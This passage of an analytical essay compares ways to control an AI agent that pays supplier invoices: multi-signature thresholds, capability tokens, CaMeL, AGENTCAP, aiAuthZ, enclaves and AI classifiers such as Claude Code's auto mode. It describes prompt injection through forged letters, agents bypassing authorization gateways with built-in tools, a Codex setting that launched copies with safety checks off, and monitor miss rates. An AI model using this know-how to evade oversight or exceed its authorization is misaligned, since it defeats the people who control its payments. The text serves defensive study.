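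When a key is split by secret sharing, the holders have to reassemble it to sign. If they do this on a computer the agent controls, the agent can copy the key and sign alone from then on. Secret sharing is therefore better suited to backups. The root zone's operators use it this way, and need five of seven shares to recover the key that protects their backups. *Threshold signatures* avoid this risk. Each signer uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature without anyone assembling the key.

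### How much protection several signers add

Suppose that five people can sign, three must do so, and an attacker manages to deceive, bribe or hack each of them with probability 0.05. The 5% is an assumption chosen for illustration. If the five fail independently, the probability that the attacker gets at least three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single signer. Requiring all five would reduce it to about 0.00003%. But if each signer is also unavailable 5% of the time, about 23% of payments would then be stuck waiting for somebody. With three of five, only about 0.12% would be.

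Safe, which makes multisig accounts for cryptocurrency, recommends giving the agent one of the keys. Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* suggests requiring two of three signatures, three of five, or five of seven. The agent signs a proposed payment and posts it to a queue, where the human signers can see and sign it. At least one person must sign, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can't empty the account. Safe warns that collecting approvals can take minutes or hours, and elsewhere rates the arrangement "Highest security, but not the fastest."

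The agent's key makes some of these thresholds weaker than they look. Once an attacker controls the agent, the agent's signature comes free. With the same 5% assumption for each person, the odds are:

| Signatures required | People still needed after the agent signs | Probability that the attacker gets enough of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 9.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 1.4% |
| 5 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.009% |

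In the smallest setup, the attacker can try both people and needs only one of them, so the firm would be safer with a single human signer and no key for the agent. Requiring two of three people to sign, and letting the agent only propose payments, lowers the attacker's chance of success to about 0.7%. Giving the agent a key saves one human signature per payment, which doesn't seem worth the added risk when the payment is large.

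### When signers fail together

All these figures assume that the signers fail independently. Suppose instead that five signers read every request on the same web page, and an attacker takes over that page with probability 0.05. When that happens, all five see a harmless payment and sign a different one. The attacker now succeeds about 5% of the time, roughly forty times the rate under independent failures. Requiring four of seven signatures would lower the independent rate to about 0.02%, but an attacker who controlled the shared page would still succeed, so the 5% risk would remain. Even if the page were compromised only 1% of the time, it would be by far the largest part of the risk.

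In practice, checkers also fail together because each trusts the others. If one person misses an error one time in ten, five people checking independently should all miss it one time in 100,000. But Anderson describes how a US Air Force plane flew from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007 with six live nuclear warheads that its crew believed were dummies. The warheads were missing for 36 hours. The schedule in the storage area was out of date, and the ground crew moved the missiles without waiting for the inspection or looking through the portholes that would have revealed the live warheads. The driver called in the identification numbers, but nobody at the control centre checked them, and the navigator didn't look at the wing that carried the live missiles.

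Anderson attributes this to people relying on others and slacking off. Suppose that each of the five signers, knowing that four others will look, becomes careless enough that an attacker succeeds against them with probability 0.2 instead of 0.05. Even if they still fail independently, the attacker succeeds against at least three of them about 5.8% of the time, slightly more often than the 5% for one careful signer.

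Requiring several signers can help even when they share much of the same information, as it did during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. American warships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, and its captain, believing that war had begun, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. All three senior officers had to agree. They had heard the same explosions, but one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, judged the situation differently and refused. Under a two-of-three rule, the other two could have overruled him.

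To get close to the 0.12%, a firm has to separate its signers in several ways. They need different devices, since an attacker who controls a shared laptop can alter what they all see. Separate phones help less if they all run the same approval app, because one bad update reaches every phone. In 2025, thieves exploited this kind of shared dependency at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, where several signers approved a payment through the same altered interface.

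Giving signers separate sources of information is harder than giving them separate equipment. If every signer relies on the agent's summary of the invoice, the agent can deceive them all with one convincing lie. At least one signer should get the facts from another source, such as the original contract. If the signers all work for the same employer, one boss can press them to sign, and one IT administrator may be able to reset all their keys. The root zone's operators chose outsiders partly for such reasons. But an outsider may know too little about the firm's suppliers to notice a strange payment, so a firm that chooses signers only for their independence may end up with people who approve every request.

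### Whether copies of one AI model count

Safe's *Multi-Agent Setup* describes an account with two agents and two people as signers. Any two signers can make a payment, so the two agents can make one without a person. The agents have separate keys and run on separate machines, so a thief who steals one key can't pay himself. But the guide doesn't require the agents to use different AI models. Its sample code fetches the pending payment and executes it, with only a comment marking where the second agent could perform a check.

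Requiring signatures from two copies of one model protects against a stolen key or a broken machine, but the signatures shouldn't count as two independent judgments. The copies have the same training and therefore probably the same blind spots, so a forged letter that deceives one is likely to deceive the other if both read it. If each copy has a 5% chance of being deceived by a given letter and the two are always deceived together, requiring both signatures leaves the risk at 5%. Two independent judges with the same error rate would reduce it to 0.25%.

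The copies may still catch some of each other's random errors, since a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Giving the second copy different documents or using another company's model should help more. Neither guarantees independence, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share a weakness that an attacker can find. Until a firm has tested how often its models fail on the same requests, it would be prudent to count all the AI signers as one and set the threshold so that they can't reach it without a person's signature.

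### A two-person requirement in EU law

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act imposes a two-person rule on one use of AI, identifying people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

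According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment now in force postponed the start of this duty for this category of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rule doesn't cover supplier payments, but it is a useful model for them because it requires competence and separate verification as well as a second person. Even so, two trained people can make the same mistake if they compare the same blurred photograph.

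### Two signatures on the €8,000 invoice

For the invoice, the firm could register three public keys with its bank, one each for the finance manager, the purchasing manager and the owner. The bank would require two signatures for any payment to an account the firm has never paid. The agent would submit the order but have no key, and each signer would read the order on a separate phone.

The two managers should check different things. The purchasing manager ordered the goods, so she can confirm that they arrived and call the person she usually deals with at the supplier about the new account. The finance manager can compare the invoice with the contract and find out who changed the supplier's record. If one of them made the change, the owner should sign in that person's place. This helps only if each manager makes the checks. If the finance manager signs because the purchasing manager says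 she has already called, only one of them has checked the payment. An impostor who answers the supplier's phone could also deceive them both.

Changes to the signing arrangements, such as adding a signer, replacing a lost key or lowering the threshold, should need at least two signatures, as payments do. Otherwise an agent with access to the bank's settings could reduce the requirement to one. Anderson warns that a bank's delegation rules must not give one person both keys, which would happen at the firm if the purchasing manager covered for the finance manager during a holiday and borrowed her phone.

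A day's wait for the second signature does little harm when the supplier's account has just changed. Requiring two signatures on every €200 bill would do more harm, because it would delay routine payments and take managers' attention away from unusual bills.

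## The case for fixed limits checked by machine

Most payments the firm's agent handles are small and go to accounts the firm has used for years. A manager who has to sign hundreds of them may stop reading them. A policy engine can check every payment against the same fixed limits, however many there are, such as which accounts the agent may pay, how much and how often. The check doesn't take the agent's explanation into account, so an attacker can't use that explanation to get a payment approved.

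People who favour fixed limits want someone to narrow the agent's authority to what the job needs before it starts work, and a machine to enforce those limits from then on. Computer scientists have studied how to do this since the 1960s. Many of their solutions rely on capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name a resource and a permitted use of it.

### The confused deputy

In 1966, when several people's programs were beginning to share one computer, researchers at MIT proposed that the system keep a list of capabilities for each running job. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a block of memory or a device, and recorded what the job could do with it. A job could start a second job and grant it some of its own capabilities with fewer rights, such as the right to run a piece of code but not to read it. The first job could later take back what it had granted, and it could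 never grant a right it didn't have.

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells it as "a nearly true story". Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. To collect statistics on which language features people used, Tymshare had the compiler write them to a file called STAT in the compiler's own directory, and gave the compiler permission to write to any file there.

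The same directory contained BILL, the company's billing records. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The customer had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from both the customer and Tymshare and couldn't indicate which it was using for which file. Refusing to write to any file in the directory could have blocked customers with a legitimate reason to write there, while refusing only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. As Tymshare added exceptions, the rule for opening a file grew to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Its engineers then let programs choose between two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two.

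With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a token for STAT, and the customer would supply a token for the debugging file instead of typing its name. Each token would both identify a file and authorize the compiler to write to it, so customers could not use the compiler's own authority to send debugging output to a file, such as BILL, for which they had no token.

An invoice agent with the firm's bank login is also a confused deputy, because it pays with the firm's authority but may take the account number from a stranger's letter. Under a strict capability design, the agent would have only one token for each supplier, good for payments to one account up to a set amount. A thief's letter with a different account number would fail, because the agent would have no token for that account. But somebody would have to issue a new token whenever a supplier really did change banks.

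### Passing authority on and taking it back

Capabilities never replaced the older method, in which each file has a list of the people who may use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) attributes this partly to three mistaken beliefs.

One argument is that the two methods are equivalent, because a table with a row for each user and a column for each file contains the same permissions whether a system stores it by row or by column. Miller and colleagues reply that the table leaves out how permissions change and how programs refer to files. When a program refers to a file by name and the system checks permission separately, one party can supply the name and another the permission, as happened at Tymshare.

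In most capability systems, a program can send a capability only to a program that it already has a capability to reach. If Alice has no connection to Bob, direct or through others, she can't give him anything. The objection that nobody can stop the holder of a capability from passing it on is correct for systems in which a capability is just a string of bits, because a program can copy such a string into any message.

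Contrary to the last belief, people can withdraw a capability after giving it away. Miller and colleagues do this with a *forwarder*, a small program that passes requests along. Alice gives Bob access to the forwarder instead of the resource itself, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. If Bob has passed his access on to Ted, the switch cuts off Ted too. The firm could put a forwarder between its agent and the bank. It could also set the forwarder to pass on only payments below €500. This is an example of *attenuation*, the narrowing of a right as one party hands it to another.

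In a mailing-list post that borrowed the title of the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, security researcher Peter Gutmann (2015) objected that anyone can "demolish" myths with well-chosen examples and theoretical solutions that may not work in practice. Hardy's experience supports part of this complaint. He reports that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the advantages. Most agents work in such a mixed system because banks and mail servers still accept ordinary logins, so a capability for one payment provides little protection if the agent can also find the bank password.

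### Granting a right by choosing

Issuing capabilities doesn't have to be laborious, and many Mac users do something similar every day. Apple's *App Sandbox Temporary Exception Entitlements* explains that a sandboxed app can reach its own storage, a few shared or public locations, and whatever the user picks in an Open or Save dialog. According to Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*, the developer decides whether picking a file lets the app only read it or also change it. Choosing the file grants permission, so the user doesn't have to answer a separate question about it. In *Aligning Security and Usability*, Yee (2004) recommends this approach of inferring what people authorize from what they point to.

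The finance manager could grant payment rights the same way. She would pick a supplier from a list, and her choice would create a token for paying that supplier's recorded account this month. The list has to appear on a screen that the agent can't operate, or the agent could pick a supplier itself.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies these ideas to AI agents by splitting the agent into two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted material, such as a supplier's letter, and extracts facts from it. Ordinary software runs the program, labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels against a policy whenever the program calls a tool.

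A letter can't add a payment to the plan, because the planning model never reads the letter. But the letter could still supply a false account number for a payment already in the plan. The policy can use the labels to catch this, by refusing any account number that came only from a letter. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt-injection tests, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to teams of agents, suggests that the design will probably cause fewer tasks to fail as models get better at planning and writing code.

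### AGENTCAP: a token for every action

Suresh and Gao leave the agent in one piece and put the check around its tools. In AGENTCAP, every tool call passes through a wrapper, which asks a policy engine for a capability token. The engine issues one only if the request meets seven conditions:

1. The agent is not in a sandbox because of earlier suspicious behaviour.
2. The policy lists the requested tool.
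3. Sensitive arguments, such as the payee, come from an acceptable source.
4. The purpose that the agent declares is one the policy permits for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already has valid tokens for any required earlier steps.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to customer data together with a way to send it out.

The token names the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose. It also contains an expiry time, a limit on the number of calls, the trust score at the time of issue, and a reference to the matching entry in the audit log. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the agent must have permission to check the balance first. The engine signs the token, and a separate gateway verifies it just before the call reaches the tool. The agent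 could lie about its purpose, so Suresh and Gao don't treat the declared purpose as evidence of good behaviour. It only stops the agent from using a token issued for one declared purpose under a different one.

The third condition is the main protection against a forged letter. The policy's author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instructions, and others as untrusted, such as the text of incoming documents. The engine refuses a payee that appears only in untrusted sources. If the same account number also appears in a trusted source, the payment can go ahead.

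Hardy would have put the payee into the token. AGENTCAP's token names a resource, such as "bank account transfers", but not the payee, so the system relies on its wrapper to send the bank the same order that the engine checked.

An agent's trust score starts at 0.8 by default and falls by 30% after each refusal or abnormal result, so three in a row bring it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. The agent loses the right to change anything after the second and enters the sandbox after the third. Each normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, so with these defaults a new agent that made one refused request would need 79 normal results before it could pay again. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the firm could plant instructions that trigger refusals.

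An agent can delegate a token to another agent, for example when a supervising agent asks a helper to pay one bill. If the original token permits action *a* on resource *r*, with a budget of *b* calls, an expiry time *e* and *d* further delegations, the new token has to satisfy

*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*.

The helper can't pay from a different account, make more calls or keep the right for longer. Since *d* falls at every step, the chain has to end. Before the gateway accepts the helper's call, it checks every link back to the token that the policy engine signed, and revoking any link invalidates the rest. The budget rule compares each helper only with its supervisor, so the gateway would also have to add up all the helpers' calls. Otherwise a supervisor with one payment left could give one payment each to two helpers.

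Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another set of prompt-injection tests, with two OpenAI models.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AGENTCAP | Attacks that succeeded with it | User's task completed under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
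| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% |

Without attacks, AGENTCAP lowered task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points because it sometimes refused legitimate calls. Progent, an earlier system in which the model writes its own rules for each task, stopped about as many AgentDojo attacks as AGENTCAP. But under attack with GPT-4o, it completed only 59.64% of tasks, compared with 74.88% for AGENTCAP. Progent's rules often blocked legitimate values that the model hadn't included in them. Writing the rules by hand seems to work better, at least when the author knows what tasks to expect.

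Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the benchmark's own tool and task descriptions, so they knew what work to expect, whereas a firm's work is less predictable. They froze the policies before the tests and included no rules aimed at particular attacks, but they ran each test only once and used fixed attacks, leaving attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. Such an attacker would look for the kinds of gap that let some attacks on GPT-4o through. In some cases, the policy didn't protect the argument that the attacker changed, or hadn't labelled the field that contained the malicious value. In others, the attacker only wanted the agent to write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

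Policies can also contain mistakes that nobody notices until a legitimate task fails. Suresh and Gao built a program that examines a policy before anyone uses it. In a sample customer-service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer's record, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded.

### aiAuthZ: moving the check to another machine

AGENTCAP protects the firm only if the agent can't get around the wrapper. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) shows how easily an agent can bypass such a control. Kodathala connected an authorization gateway to two agent programs and left their built-in tools for files, web access and system commands switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with those tools, without calling the gateway.

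Kodathala's own gateway runs on a separate computer for which the agent has no credentials, so the agent can neither read nor change the rules. He offers three ways to deal with an agent going around the gateway. The weakest is a program that checks whether anyone has left overlapping tools switched on. A stronger one is to put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest, according to Kodathala, is to keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, which adds them to a request only after approving it. An agent that goes around this gateway can still send a message to the bank, but the message will lack the credentials the bank needs to act on it.

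aiAuthZ also checks who gave the agent its instructions. Each user's message carries a code computed with that user's secret key, and every tool call has to cite the latest verified message. The gateway then applies that user's permissions, along with limits on arguments and on the number of calls. A stranger who tells the agent "the owner has approved this" gains nothing. In nine cases based on incidents from *Agents of Chaos*, the full system blocked all nine attacks, while a version without the identity check blocked four.

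The identity check wouldn't help with the supplier's letter, however, because the finance manager did ask the agent to pay the bills. The letter misdirects a payment she is authorized to make, so only a rule about the payee can stop it. Kodathala tested such a rule, a list of known payees, on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two recent models. It blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker, although no attack succeeded against either model even without the gateway. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% in this small test.

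Kodathala also ran eight attack scenarios on 15 models. The models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool. As he acknowledges, a rule forbidding a tool can be expected to block it, but it gives the firm the same protection whichever model it uses.

aiAuthZ runs its check on a separate machine because an agent that takes over its own computer can disable any check running there. Its tests don't include a direct comparison with CaMeL or Progent, so they don't show how much security comes from moving the check. AGENTCAP's rules about where arguments come from and aiAuthZ's separate machine solve different problems, and a firm could use both.

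### Putting the key and the rules in one device

A policy engine can refuse a payment, but if the bank accepts any order signed with the firm's key, anyone who obtains the key can bypass the engine. The firm can prevent this by keeping the key and the rules in the same protected device, either an enclave or a hardware security module that can run the firm's own code. The device then signs only orders that pass the rules.

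The firm could load a small program containing its rules into an enclave. The program then generates a signing key that never leaves the enclave. An attestation shows the bank which program holds the key, and the bank records the matching public key. To pay a bill, the agent sends the program the complete order. The program checks the order's payee and amount against the limits and signs only if they pass.

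The agent has to send the whole order because a digest reveals neither the payee nor the amount. A daily limit also requires a running total. If the program keeps that total in a file on the agent's computer, the agent can restore yesterday's copy and spend the allowance again, so the total has to be stored where the agent can't reset it. The clock and the list of payees need the same protection. Even then, the protection lasts only as long as the hardware resists attack.

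*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying similar limits to the agent's whole working environment. Before the agent starts, it must submit a list of the files, websites, tools and outputs it needs. The system then builds an isolated compartment with only those functions, so an agent that didn't ask for network access has no network function to call. Passwords and keys stay in a gateway outside the compartment, and the list can require a person to confirm actions such as transferring funds. The paper assumes that the hardware isolation works and that the policies come from a "trusted management plane", meaning administrators and systems outside the agent's control.

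Someone still has to be able to change the rules, and that person can undo this protection. The program in the enclave could require signatures from named managers before accepting new limits. One manager might be allowed to lower a limit or remove a payee immediately, while raising a limit or adding a payee could require two signatures and a day's delay. Replacing the program should be at least as hard, because a new version could leave out the rules. If the bank checks attestations, it will notice when a different program submits a key for enrolment.

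### When people write their own rules

A firm can ask its security staff to write a policy, but people who use agents at home would have to write their own. Yan (2026) tested whether such policies protect users in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Yan registered the study's outcomes and analysis in advance, then analysed results from 113 people who didn't work in the software industry.

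Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another had an AI model approve some actions and refer the rest to them, including all seven overreach actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

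The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than in the group with the AI reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included setup time.

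Participants mostly avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent later asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreach actions. People who reviewed each action individually approved only 40.3%. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under standing rules, a person had approved 133. Most people chose "ask" even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreach actions without interfering with any of the day's tasks.

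These results are evidence against asking consumers to write broad rules, but weaker evidence against a firm's payment limits. The four categories were coarse, and someone who wants an airport taxi but not a lounge pass can't sensibly answer "never" to spending money. A rule about one supplier, one account and one amount is much easier to settle in advance. The participants also had no real money at stake. Yan added people to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, though the result was similar without them. The study can't show why that group approved more overreach when asked.

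The study also shows that such rules can be hard to apply to real tools. To enforce "never delete anything", a program needs a list of the tools that delete things. Yan had a language model classify tools from their descriptions, and in a simulation its errors let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. The fixed rule therefore still depended on a model's judgment about what each tool does.

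### What a rule can do about the €8,000 invoice

Suppose the firm's policy lets the agent pay known accounts up to €10,000 per payment. If the agent adds a zero to an €8,000 payment, the program rejects it. The program also rejects the payment if a stranger emails the agent instructions to send the €8,000 to an unknown account. No argument about urgency or a special discount can change either result.

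The changed bank details are harder to handle. If the firm's list contains suppliers' names, a thief's account passes once someone enters it in the supplier's record. If the list contains account numbers, the program blocks the thief but also blocks a supplier who has really changed banks, just as Kodathala's list blocked a legitimate first payment.

AGENTCAP's check on sources has the same problem if a forged account number is already in a trusted record. The engine refuses a new number that appears only in the letter. But if a clerk copied the number from a forged letter into the supplier's record last week, and the policy treats that record as trusted, the number passes the check. Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their system can't compensate for trust in the wrong source.

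More detailed rules don't remove the difficulty. Two orders can have the same supplier, amount, new account number and date of change, even though in one case the supplier changed banks and in the other a thief wrote the letter. A program that receives only these facts has to give the same answer for both orders, however many rules it contains. The firm could give it another fact, such as whether the bank says the account holder's name matches the supplier's. This would catch a careless thief, but not one who has opened an account in a matching name.

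Defenders of fixed limits reply that the program doesn't have to settle such cases. It can pay routine bills, refuse payments that break a firm limit, and send the rest to a person. If only two of the afternoon's forty requests involve new accounts, the finance manager has time to investigate both. This is a good answer as long as she does investigate them. But Yan's participants, who received fewer prompts than people asked to approve every action, approved a larger share of the overreach they saw.

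The firm can require more from the manager than a yes or no. Its program could hold any payment to a changed account, including the €8,000, until she has recorded whom she called at the supplier and signed the new account details. The program can't verify that the call took place, but the signed record would show who vouched for the new details.

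## The case for a second AI model as approver

A finance manager with forty payment requests in an afternoon can try to read them all, but a programmer who works with AI agents may get many more. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions taken within OpenAI by its coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the agent's sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but a second AI model reviewed them instead. It approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

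People who favour an *automated approver*, an AI model that allows or refuses another agent's actions, argue that nobody can review 720 requests carefully and that many people stop trying. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent had started 25% of interactive sessions with permission prompts off. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and these rules were often broad enough to cover any Python program. OpenAI's researchers found one settings file that permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safety checks off. Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) reports that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of requests and started 13.4% of sessions with approvals off.

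Fixed limits also reduce the number of prompts, but they can't judge context. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, while the same upload to a public one may leak company secrets. A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on her own computer, but the agent might delete the shared ones. Unlike a rule that matches the text of a command, a model can take her request into account, though it may misread what she wanted.

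### How auto mode reaches a decision

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out the order of the checks:

1. The software applies the user's own rules for allowing, refusing or asking about particular actions. It suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
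2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, mainly shell commands and network operations.

The classifier works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It first gives a quick yes or no, erring towards blocking. If it flags the action, it looks at the same material again and reasons step by step. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But it also lets more dangerous actions through, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

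The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except lookups such as file searches) and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls, such as the text of a web page. The agent therefore can't argue for its actions, and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent. Anthropic's description of these inputs covers reviews that Claude Code requests itself, but in many sessions the company's servers now do the reviewing.

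By default, the classifier blocks the agent from running code it has just downloaded, sending sensitive data outside the project, deploying to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk or granting access rights. Some rules protect human oversight by barring the agent from approving its own code changes, merging a change that no person has approved, or typing into its own interface to change its permissions.

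The user can lift many of these blocks by asking for the exact action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the example of a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. "Force-push this branch" authorizes the push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Other blocks, including the built-in rule against leaking data, stay in place whatever the user says in the conversation.

When the classifier refuses an action, the agent learns the reason and usually tries another approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If she approves the action, auto mode resumes. She can also list actions that must always come to her for approval.

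### Which products use it by default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview and advised people to use it in isolated environments. In August it became the default on several plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed in November that it is now the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Non-interactive runs, programs built with Anthropic's developer kit, and organisations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on three plans.

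OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation still listed the user as Codex's default reviewer and Auto-review as an option. The two products differ most in what the approver can read. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what the approver can read in Codex.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
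| Agent's explanations to the user | Withheld | Included |
| Results of tool calls | Withheld | Included where relevant |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Withheld | Withheld |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

A Codex user can overrule a refusal, but her approval covers only one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer may still refuse it. Kiro's version is off by default and uses an Anthropic model. The model can approve an action, block it, or mark it as uncertain, in which case Kiro refers it to the user. In a week of internal use, about 2% of reviewed actions went to a person this way.

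Software teams have also begun to let models approve code before it goes into a shared project. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced this option in September; it is off unless an administrator enables it. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the project's maintainers. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lets a team set how many people must approve changes to each part of its code, and which parts Claude may approve changes to.

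### The test with 1,053 people

The main evidence that a model can do better than people comes from a controlled study Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

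The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, whereas the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

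| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Keeping the testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. If people and the classifier made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught six, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to notice too.

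Data from real use also support this. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

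### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people let it run for longer. The announcement that contains the study also advertises that auto mode users on business plans ship about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest is a reason to want an independent replication, but a few favourable choices in the analysis could not explain a gap as large as 13.6% to 89%.

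The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, so someone looking after her own company's database might read more carefully. Yan's participants refused about 60% of the overreach when they reviewed every action, though they had only a few simple actions to consider. The 13.6% therefore isn't a general measure of how well people supervise agents. But fatigue can't fully explain that figure, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

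The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Most requests are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and Codex's automated reviewer approves about 99%. The 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative because users do seem to read the plans, although some surely reject them because they want a different feature, not because they have noticed a danger. A firm could take this as a reason to ask people fewer, larger questions.

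The comparison of flagged sessions has a different weakness. Users chose their own mode, so the people who approved manually may have been doing riskier work.

The study's most important limit is that it measured attention to one visible command. The agent didn't explain why the command was necessary, try again after a refusal or split the harm into innocent-looking steps. The study also didn't show how the classifier handles an agent that does these things. The classifier's 89% came from commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, while it caught 83% of the 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, the classifier missed about 7% of synthetic attacks designed to defeat it.

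Codex's reviewer has similar limits. Trębacz and colleagues report that it refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far and 99.3% of those involving prompt injection. People and AI systems that tried to mislead it still got commands approved.

The study makes a good case for having a classifier approve routine commands in place of a tired programmer. It doesn't show that a classifier is better than a manager who gets two unusual payment requests a day and investigates both. Anthropic doesn't claim this, and still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its engineers earlier wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases.

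### Shared blind spots

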